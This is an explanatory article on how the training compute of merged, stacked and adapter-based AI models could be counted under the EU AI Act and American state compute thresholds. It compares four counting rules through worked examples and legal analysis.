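# Counting training compute for merged and derivative AI models under regulatory thresholds

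## Training compute and models built from other models' weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Under laws in the European Union and several American states, once a model's training compute passes a fixed number, its developer must take steps such as assessing risks, reporting incidents or publishing a safety framework. Training compute is easiest to establish when one company runs one large computation from start to finish. But a developer can also take existing models, often published by other people, and combine their weights (the models' internal numbers) into a new model within minutes. The new model's training compute then depends on which operations count under the law.

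### Weights and the cost of training

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a sequence of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most heavily trained models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

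Training starts from nearly random weights and improves them step by step. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training program compares the predictions with the actual tokens and computes a measure of error called the loss. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch.

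The cost of all this is simple to estimate. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractional values. For each token in a forward pass, nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the program performs two calculations of that size in every layer: one finds how the layer's own weights should change, the other carries the error back to the layer before. Together the two passes take about 6P per token. For D tokens:

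- training: C ≈ 6 × P × D
- forward passes only: C ≈ 2 × P × D

The first formula also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The formula is an approximation for large "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the number of active weights replaces P.

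Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An NVIDIA A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its theoretical maximum speed, but chips in real training runs manage perhaps half that speed. A thousand A100s would therefore take about three and a half weeks to complete the run.

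A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. In one of its examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

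Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Among the other models in the Commission's examples, one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The forward-only formula covers running a finished model, including in tests. Running the 7-billion-parameter model over a million tokens of test questions takes about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is trivial compared with training but large compared with a merge.

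### Why laws count compute

A law aimed at powerful models needs a way to identify them. The Commission judged a precise list of capabilities unfeasible and chose training compute instead, because it combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for basing regulatory thresholds on training compute. Their central evidence was scaling laws, the experimental finding that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and a more able model can do more damage if it is misused or fails at something people rely on. The practical advantages mattered as much. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they know the approximate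 compute before they begin, and a regulator can require precautions while training is still under way. Firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A high threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. At the chip prices of the time, Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

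California's legislature valued much the same properties. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Heim and Koessler proposed the compute threshold as an initial filter for identifying which models a regulator should examine. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. They called compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute is only loosely correlated with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk.

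Part of Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds fits merged models badly. They argued that a threshold would be hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less compute gets a less capable model. That is true for a given architecture and training method when the developer starts from scratch, but much less clear when the developer starts from finished weights. They noted a mild form of this problem with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Fine-tuning usually used around 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, yet it and other later improvements could raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They recommended counting only the original run, partly because re-measuring every fine-tuned version was impractical, whereas European law counts fine-tuning as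 well.

Three numbers recur in the laws now on the books.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it marks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines on the AI Act | General-purpose AI model, if it also generates language, or images or video from text | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act | Presumed general-purpose model "with systemic risk" | Same dates |
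| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | "Frontier model" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | "Frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | "Frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| 10^26 operations | United States, Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models subject to federal reporting | Rescinded |

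The European dates match the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service keeps current. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the American rows, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell, confirms that California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26, the figure in President Biden's order. The starting dates come from three other law firms: Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) for California, Davis Polk for New York and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois.

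The example model's 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP is above the lowest of these numbers, about a thirtieth of the middle one and about a three-hundredth of the highest. A developer would reach 10^25 FLOP by, for instance, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. According to Crowell, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026.

### How merging works

Developers make a merged model by computing its weights from the weights of two or more existing models, called its parents. They usually do this to combine the parents' skills. For example, merging a model fine-tuned for mathematics with one fine-tuned for Japanese can sometimes produce a model that is good at both, without further training. Merged models are a type of derivative model, as are models made by fine-tuning or enlarging an existing one.

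The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. The parent models must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the parents. A developer can also give one parent more influence, for example by counting its weights at 70 per cent and the other's at 30 per cent.

Other methods combine the changes that fine-tuning made to each parent's weights. They suit parents fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, known as the base model. Task arithmetic subtracts the base's weights from each parent's, which leaves a list of differences called a "task vector" for each parent. It adds these vectors together, usually after multiplying them by a scaling factor, and then adds the total to the base's weights.

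Differences from separate parents can push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is a refinement that addresses this. It first discards the small differences in each list, assuming they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining positive and negative differences separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the differences with that sign and adds the result to the base, again with a scaling factor.

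The methods can produce different values for the same weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.58, 0.47 and 0.56 in three fine-tuned parents, giving differences of +0.08, −0.03 and +0.06. Averaging the parents gives about 0.54. Task arithmetic with a scaling factor of 1 adds all three differences to the base, giving 0.61. If TIES trims none of the differences, it drops the negative one and adds the average of the other two to the base, giving 0.57.

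Stacking copies whole layers from the parent models and places them one after another, with no arithmetic on the weights. A developer with two 32-layer parents might take layers 1 to 24 of the first and layers 9 to 32 of the second, which makes a 48-layer model. If the parents have 7 billion parameters each, the stacked model has roughly 10 billion. The layers must have the same width, and joining them often harms performance somewhat, so developers may train the stacked model further to repair it. The compute for this further training is 6PD, as for any ordinary training.

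### What a merge costs

Averaging two models of 7 billion parameters takes one addition and one multiplication for each pair of weights, or 1.4 × 10^10 operations in total. This arithmetic takes less time than reading the files from disk. Averaging in unequal shares, task arithmetic and TIES need a few more operations per weight, so the total remains roughly 10^10 to 10^11. By the forward-pass formula, a 7-billion-parameter model also uses 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP to process a single token.

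Training the example model took about 24 trillion times as many operations as that average. Even the test on a million tokens takes a million times more operations than the merge, so trying out many merges to find a good one can use far more compute than making any of them.

### Why the parents usually share a base

A developer can average the weights of two models of the same shape that different companies trained from scratch, but the result is usually useless, because the position of a weight has no fixed meaning across separate training runs. For example, a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two internal units can compute x − y if the first unit receives x, the second receives y, and the output is the first minus the second. A second network can also compute x − y with the units swapped, so that its first unit receives y, its second receives x, and its output is the second minus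 the first. If a developer averages these two networks, each internal unit receives half of x and half of y, and each output weight is the mean of +1 and −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore always outputs 0.

Large models contain many thousands of such interchangeable units, and training runs with different random starting points arrange them differently. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and leaves most units in their original roles, so averaging two parent models fine-tuned from the same base tends to produce another working model. Researchers have devised ways to reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but merging fine-tuned versions of one base remains the normal practice. The parents of a typical merged model therefore share most of their training compute, which comes from the single large run that produced the base.

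Suppose two developers each fine-tune the example model and a third person averages the resulting weights. The base run took 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, each fine-tuning run perhaps 1 per cent of that, and the merge 1.4 × 10^10, which is far too small to affect any estimate of the total. Counting only the merge puts the merged model about thirteen orders of magnitude below 10^23, while counting the base run even once puts it above. Whether the model crosses a threshold therefore depends almost entirely on how much of its parents' compute is counted, and on whether the base run they share counts once or twice.

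## Four rules for counting a merged model's compute

A law could count a merged model's compute in at least four ways. It could count only the training done after the developer obtained the parents, or assign the merged model the total of its most heavily trained parent. It could also add up the totals of all the parents, or count each training run in the model's whole history once.

### The lineage as a graph

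The rules are easiest to compare on a drawing of the model's lineage. Each training run is a point, with an arrow to every later run or merge that started from its weights. If developers only fine-tune, the drawing is a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines such a tree, in which the root is a pre-trained model, every other model has exactly one parent, and a model's ancestors are the models on the path from the root to it.

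Merging can rejoin lines of models that split from the same base. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Families that included merges formed directed acyclic graphs rather than trees, which means a model can have several parents but can't be its own ancestor. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative model.

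In a tree, only one path leads from the root to each model, so the model's compute is the sum of the training runs along that path. When models with a shared base are merged, the base's training run lies on more than one path to the merged model, so the rule must specify how many times to count it.

### The formulas

Let C(m) be the compute that a rule assigns to model m, and let n(m) be the compute that m's developer used for training after obtaining the parent models p₁, p₂ and so on. For a base model, which has no parents, n(m) is the compute used for the whole pre-training run.

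- New-training-only rule: C(m) = n(m)
- Largest-parent rule: C(m) = n(m) + the largest of C(p₁), C(p₂), …
- Sum-of-parents rule: C(m) = n(m) + C(p₁) + C(p₂) + …
- Each-run-once rule: C(m) = the sum of n(r) over every distinct run r in the lineage of m, including any new training of m itself

The largest-parent and sum-of-parents formulas use the parents' totals, which are calculated with the same formula, and so on back to the base. The largest-parent total is thus the compute along whichever path from the base to the model used the most. The sum-of-parents rule counts each training run once for every path from it to the model, while the each-run-once rule counts it only once, however many paths there are. From lowest to highest, the totals are therefore new-training-only, largest-parent, each-run-once and sum-of-parents, though some may be equal. For a model with no merges in its history,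 all the rules except new-training-only give the same total.

The arithmetic of the merge itself is too small to matter, so the examples below treat it as zero.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. Two other developers each train a copy further with 10^24 FLOP, one on mathematics and one on Japanese. A fourth party averages the weights of the two resulting models and does no further training.

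Training each parent took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, counting the base run and the parent's own fine-tuning. Under the largest-parent rule, the merged model's count is also 6 × 10^24. The sum-of-parents rule adds the two parents and gives 1.2 × 10^25. The each-run-once rule adds the shared base run (5 × 10^24) and the two fine-tuning runs (1 × 10^24 each) and gives 7 × 10^24.

In a second example, the parent models are unrelated. Two companies each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model from scratch, and someone merges the two models.

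| Rule | Parents share a base | Unrelated parents |
|---|---|---|
| New-training-only | about 0 | about 0 |
| Largest-parent | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Sum-of-parents | **1.2 × 10^25** | **1.2 × 10^25** |
| Each-run-once | 7 × 10^24 | **1.2 × 10^25** |

The figures in bold are above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. When the parents share a base, only the sum-of-parents rule puts the merged model over the threshold. Its total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP higher than the each-run-once total because it counts the base run twice. Each fine-tuning run in this example uses 20 per cent as much compute as the base run. At a more typical 1 per cent, the sum-of-parents total would still be over the threshold, at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5.1 × 10^24 for each-run-once.

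Unrelated parents share no training run that could be counted twice, so the two rules give the same total. Merges of unrelated parents are less common, because averaging unrelated models rarely works. They can arise when a developer stacks layers from different models, or uses several models as the parts of a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each token.

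### Counting a shared ancestor more than once

Double counting also arises within a single company. Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during a training run and average several of them at the end. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer averages the checkpoints from 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the way through. If each checkpoint counts as a parent, the sum-of-parents rule gives 4 + 4.5 + 5 = 13.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the actual computation. The each-run-once rule counts the stretches between checkpoints as separate runs and gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

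The error grows when people merge models that are already merges. A developer can make two different merged models from the two fine-tuned parents in the first example, one weighted 70 per cent towards the mathematics model and the other 70 per cent towards the Japanese model. Each has a sum-of-parents total of 1.2 × 10^25. Merging these two gives 2.4 × 10^25, and if the developer again makes two versions and merges them, the total doubles again. After k rounds of merging, including the first, the total is 2^k × 6 × 10^24.

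| Rounds of merging | Sum-of-parents | Each-run-once | Largest-parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 6.1 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

By the fifth round, the model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, although nobody has trained anything since the two original fine-tuning runs. Some models do go through several merges. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a paper on predicting models' test scores from their relatives, lists a family of 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B through fine-tuning and single or repeated merges.

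*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting a shared base once and then adding the compute unique to each parent. It recommends the same for checkpoints. It argues that counting every parent in full would overstate what merging does for a model's capabilities and could discourage a useful technique. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind combined weights but do not mention shared ancestors.

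### Parents that contribute only a part

The formulas so far treat a parent as either in the lineage or out of it. Suppose the merge of unrelated parents uses 99 per cent of one and 1 per cent of the other. Counting each run once still gives 1.2 × 10^25, half of it from a parent that barely affects the weights. Multiplying each parent's compute by its share of the mix seems natural.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) showed in *modelDNA* that each parent's share of a merged model can sometimes be estimated from samples of the weights, because the common merging methods are close to weighted sums of the parents. They tested this on Monarch-7B, a merge of three fine-tuned models whose maker had published shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent. Their estimates were all within about one percentage point of these figures. But the method needs a list of possible parents. When they left out a model's true parent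 and offered its grandparents instead, the calculation gave one grandparent a share of 44 per cent, which reflected distant ancestry rather than how the model was made.

Even with perfect information, a single share for each parent can be hard to define. NeuralPipe-7B, another of Bin Adil and Aamir's test cases, blends two models in proportions that change from layer to layer, in opposite directions for two types of weights. Averaging the published proportions evenly across the layers gives each parent about half, but Bin Adil and Aamir's single best fit to the sampled weights was 64 and 36 per cent. *SuperMerge* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate proportion for every parent in every layer, and notes that under AdaMerging, an earlier method, many layers contribute nothing to the merged model.

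Task arithmetic causes a different problem, because the weighted count can change with the scaling factors even when the training behind the model is the same. The method combines scaled differences from the base, so the base's share is one minus the sum of the scaling factors. In the first worked example, a factor of 0.5 for each parent gives each parent a share of 0.5 and the base a share of 0, for a weighted count of 6 × 10^24. A factor of 1 gives shares of 1, 1 and −1, and the count becomes 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 × 10^24. Developers also subtract a parent's differences to weaken something it learned, and that parent's training would then reduce the total.

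The most serious problem is dilution. When the shares are positive and add up to one, a weighted total is an average, so it can never be higher than the largest parent's total and is usually lower. Suppose a base model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a developer trained it for another 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Averaging that model equally with its own base would give a weighted count of 7 × 10^24. The merged model would fall below the threshold even though its lineage includes all the training that put its parent above it. A weighted rule would therefore need a floor, most simply the largest parent's total. But with positive shares, that floor would always determine the count, so the rule would give the same results as the largest-parent rule and require more paperwork.

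A cut-off for small contributions is simpler than weighting. Existing proposals base it on the size of the training run, not on the share of the mix. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that American rules count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which about 14.4 per cent more compute lowers a model's loss by 2 per cent, enough to distinguish from noise.

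Neither cut-off would exclude an unrelated parent trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, however small its share of the mix. A cut-off based on that share would exclude it, but then none of the parents would count in a merge of 100 parents at 1 per cent each. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the equivalent problem with fine-tuning by applying their limit to the total for all the fine-tuning runs.

**Stacks.** Under the each-run-once rule, a developer who combines the first 16 layers of one 32-layer model with the last 16 of another counts both parents' training runs in full. About half of each parent's training operations took place in the surviving layers, but nobody could have produced those layers with half the compute, because they learned as part of a complete network. The discarded later layers passed error signals back to the early ones, and the discarded early layers supplied the late ones with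 their inputs. When a stack repeats layers, counting by layers would instead overstate the compute. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers built from a single 32-layer model, so a layer-based count would give it one and a half times the parent's compute before any further training, rather than counting the parent's run once.

**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while keeping the base model's weights fixed, or "frozen". The developer can then add the adapter's effect to the base's weights, which leaves a model of the original size. Training an adapter takes more compute than its size suggests, because every token still passes through the whole base and the error signal still travels back through it. Training skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights. Erben and colleagues put the compute at 4 FLOP per token for each frozen weight, instead of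 the usual 6. An adapter with 100 million weights on a 70-billion-parameter base therefore takes about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP for a billion tokens, two-thirds of the compute for fine-tuning the whole model.

The result depends on where the adapter goes in the graph. An adapter is useless without its base, so it makes sense to treat it as a training run that follows the base run. For the 5 × 10^24 base, every rule except new-training-only then gives a total barely above 5 × 10^24. If the base and the adapted model instead count as two parents, the sum-of-parents rule gives just over 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold even though the adapter's training added less than 0.01% to the compute.

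### The case for each rule

A workable rule should use facts developers can obtain, and its result should not change when people merge the same models repeatedly. It should also treat equal models the same way and count every large training effort.

| Rule | Facts needed | Stable under repeated merging | Equal treatment | Large efforts left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-training-only | Developer's own records | Yes | Poor | All earlier training |
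| Largest-parent | Total of the largest parent | Yes | Fair | Runs off the heaviest path |
| Sum-of-parents | Total of every parent | No | Poor | None |
| Each-run-once | Full lineage and the size of each run | Yes | Good, for equal training | None |

Pistillo and Villalobos argued that models with the same capabilities deserve equal treatment, whatever technique produced them. For models that build on earlier ones, they discussed "adjusted compute", the compute a developer would need to reach the same performance from scratch. None of the four rules measures adjusted compute, and estimating it requires testing the finished model. The rules can at best treat models equally in a different sense, by giving the same total to models with the same training behind them.

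To apply that narrower test to the first example, suppose one developer trains the base on mathematics and then trains the result on Japanese, instead of merging two separate models. The total is 7 × 10^24 under every rule that counts earlier training. For the merged version, each-run-once also gives 7 × 10^24, but largest-parent gives 6 × 10^24 and sum-of-parents gives 1.2 × 10^25.

*MeMo* (2026), a paper on storing documents in a separate "memory" model, reports a real example of this choice. When a second batch of documents arrived, the researchers could train on it separately and merge, or retrain on both batches together. Merging took about 48 GPU-hours across both arrivals and retraining took about 72, because retraining repeated the work on the first batch. The each-run-once rule would still give the two final models the same total, because the retrained model does not descend from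 the abandoned first run. The merged model was somewhat less accurate despite having the same total.

The new-training-only rule is the least burdensome for developers, because someone who merges two downloaded models knows what training they did themselves but may know little about the parents. The rule also keeps hobbyists out of laws meant for large companies, and if a parent was above the threshold, its original developer may already have duties. The drawback is that identical weights can have very different totals. A company that trains the base and then fine-tunes it would count 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while an outsider who did the same fine-tuning would count 10^24.

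The argument for the largest-parent rule is that combining models mostly rearranges abilities they already have. Erben and colleagues recommended it for mixtures of experts and other models that start from existing weights. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one, would count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. They acknowledged that developers could "hide" compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but saw no evidence of this and suggested that regulators reconsider if it appeared. If ten teams each trained the 5 × 10^24 base for another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a merge of their models would count as 9 × 10^24 under this rule, a fifth of the 4.5 × 10^25 in its lineage. Erben and colleagues' advice also leaves unclear how to count a model made by averaging several models and then training the result. It is a merge, for which they would add the unique runs, but it also starts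 from existing weights, for which they would take the maximum.

The sum-of-parents rule is useful mainly as a ceiling. It needs only the parents' totals, so a developer can apply it without knowing whether they share a base. Because it never undercounts, a model it puts below the threshold is also below under every other rule here. The largest-parent total is a floor for the each-run-once total, so if the first is above the threshold, the second is too. Tracing the shared runs is necessary only when the threshold lies between the largest-parent total and the sum of the parents' totals, as in the first worked example.

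Each-run-once has the strongest case as a measure of training compute because it adds up the computation that took place. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same total when a developer combines independently trained models and then trains them further, because it treats them as one model and counts all the computation used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, likewise includes the compute of pre-trained base models used as components. The rule has an awkward effect when many small runs accumulate. A merge of 100 models, each fine-tuned with 1 per cent of the base's compute, has twice the base's total.

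This rule's main weakness is that it needs information that is often missing. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, according to figures that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their software can fill part of the gap by comparing samples of a model's weights with those of known base models. In a small test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models scored and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. Such comparisons can show that two parents share a base, but not how much compute the base took. If the base's developer has not published that figure, outsiders must estimate it. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, which is larger than the 1.7-fold difference between the sum-of-parents and each-run-once totals in the first worked example.

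## How the EU AI Act counts the compute of a merged model

The AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk in a single sentence and leaves most of the detail on how to count compute to other texts. A recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles, describes what the count covers. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines applies that description to merged models. Only the articles are legally binding, but courts use recitals to interpret them, and the guidelines explain how the Commission interprets them.

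### The threshold and its recital

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any general-purpose model that has them is a model with systemic risk. The article does not mention merging or specify whose computation counts. On the narrowest reading, only the training that a merged model's maker did after the merge counts, and often there is none.

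The 2026 amendments did not change this sentence. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and mainly gave organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* labels new and amended passages, and nothing in Article 51 is labelled.

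Under Recital 111, the count includes the computation used for any work before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Merging is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended. A merged model's parents were trained through these activities, and the recital does not limit the count to work by one company.

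The word "intended" in the recital can be read in two ways. A company that pre-trained a base model two years ago meant to improve that model, not a merge that someone else would later make from it. If the intention must concern the merged model itself, the par models' training might not count. The training does count if it is enough that someone meant to improve the weights that ended up in the merged model. The case for counting the parents therefore depends heavily on the guidelines.

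### The status of the guidelines

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also expects to assess each case on its facts. But the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's interpretation may therefore have to challenge it in court.

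The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives their date as 18 July 2025 and lists no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but both dates appear to be mistakes, since its summary matches the 2025 version. The 2025 paragraph numbers therefore still apply, although some of the guidelines' internal cross-references are wrong. For example, paragraph 63 cites paragraph 115 for the definition of "training compute", which is actually in paragraph 118.

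### Two definitions of training compute

Paragraph 118 gives training compute two meanings. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for testing whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. This includes all the direct compute and the compute used for some supporting work, such as generating private synthetic data.

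| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| What the test decides | Whether a model is general-purpose | Whether the law presumes systemic risk |
| Where the number appears | Commission guidelines | Article 51(2) of the Act |
| Compute counted | Direct contributions to parameter updates | Cumulative training compute |
| Instruction on merged weights | None | Paragraph 121 |
| Effect of exceeding it | An indication, which the model's actual range of abilities can override | A presumption, which the provider can contest |

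Under paragraph 119, providers should include in the cumulative count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission chose a general rule because it considered a complete list unfeasible, given how varied training methods are and how quickly they change. The rule replaces the recital's test of intention with a test of contribution. Training the parent models contributed to the merged model's capabilities, whatever their developers intended.

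### What paragraph 121 includes

Paragraph 121 explicitly covers models that developers create by merging or averaging weights. It also covers models that integrate existing weights in other ways, and gives the example of weight initialisation, where a training run starts from existing weights instead of random ones. The wording is broad enough to include models made by stacking layers from different models. In all these cases, the cumulative count should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

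The phrase "combined model weights" is ambiguous, but it makes sense only if it covers the weights that went into the merge. If it referred only to the weights that came out, providers would count just the training done after the merge, as under the new-training-only rule, and the paragraph would have no purpose. A plain merge involves no later training, and if a developer does train the merged model further, paragraph 119 already includes that compute. The Commission's approach therefore excludes the new-training-only rule.

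The largest-parent rule fits the text poorly too, because it leaves out the separate training of every parent but one. The study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended that rule for models that start from existing weights, but not for merges. The Commission did not adopt this distinction, and a single sentence in paragraph 121 gives the same instruction for both.

The Commission also sets no minimum share for a parent. If a developer mixes in 1 per cent of an unrelated model, the general rule in paragraph 119 still applies, so that model's training compute counts if the training contributed to the merged model's capabilities. A provider could argue that such a small share contributed nothing, but it would need evidence, such as a comparison of the merged model with and without that parent.

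### Whether a shared base counts once or twice

Paragraph 121 requires the provider to include the parents' compute, but that wording does not settle how many times to count a base model the parents share. In the earlier example of two parents fine-tuned from a 5 × 10^24 FLOP base, the merged model has 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the base is counted once and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, if it is counted twice.

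The argument for counting it once starts from Article 51(2), which concerns the amount of computation that developers used. In the example, they used 7 × 10^24 operations. The higher figure counts 5 × 10^24 of those operations twice, although developers ran them only once.

The Commission's method for estimating compute from hardware use supports the same reading. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider makes a separate estimate for each period and adds the results. Paragraph 128 requires the periods to add up to the total duration of training, which they would not do if the provider entered the base run twice.

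Another clue is in paragraph 122, which lists compute that providers may leave out. Training software often repeats part of the forward pass during the backward pass to avoid keeping every intermediate result in memory. The Commission lets providers leave out this repeated computation even though the chips perform it, so it would be strange to count a single training run twice.

The case for counting the base twice relies on the guidelines' terminology. Paragraph 118 defines training compute as a property of a model, and paragraph 121 uses the same term for what a provider must include. Each parent in the example is a model with training compute of 6 × 10^24, so the two parents total 1.2 × 10^25. The exclusions in paragraph 122 do not mention shared ancestors, so one could infer that the Commission saw no reason to deduct their compute. This reading is also easier to apply for someone who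 knows the parents' totals but not how they divide into separate runs.

Counting once is the stronger reading. The exclusions in paragraph 122 are only examples, so an omission there proves little, and a definition in non-binding guidelines cannot increase the amount of computation the Act refers to. Counting twice also gives absurd totals for repeated merges, such as the 6.1 × 10^27 calculated earlier for ten rounds. Still, neither the Act nor the guidelines directly settles the question, and none of the worked examples in the annex involves a merge.

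The argument is stronger still when one company makes both parents and the merge. In paragraph 23, the Commission lists merging among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. It therefore treats everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model, with a lifecycle that begins when that run starts. The company's base, its two fine-tuned versions and their merge are then stages of one model, which has had one pre-training run. The Commission applies different considerations when somebody else modifies the model, so this argument does not apply to a merge of downloaded models.

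### Two small parents near the lower threshold

Suppose two developers each train a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, each run takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that indicates a general-purpose model. A third party then merges the two models by stacking layers from both. If both training runs count, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If only compute used on the merged model itself counts, and nobody trains it further, the total is practically zero.

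Paragraph 121 does not resolve this, because it covers only cumulative compute, and the lower threshold uses the narrower definition. The parents' training arguably contributed directly to parameter updates, since it produced the stack's weights. The opposing argument is that those updates took place in other models, and that the Commission would have mentioned combined weights in the narrower definition if it had wanted to include them.

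The first argument is somewhat better. The narrower definition seems designed to exclude indirect contributions such as data generation, and training a parent's weights is a direct contribution. But the words "in the model" make this uncertain.

If two parent models share a base, adding their training totals counts the base run twice. For example, if the base run took 5 × 10^22 FLOP and fine-tuning took 10^22 FLOP for each parent, counting every run once gives 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. Adding the parents' totals gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

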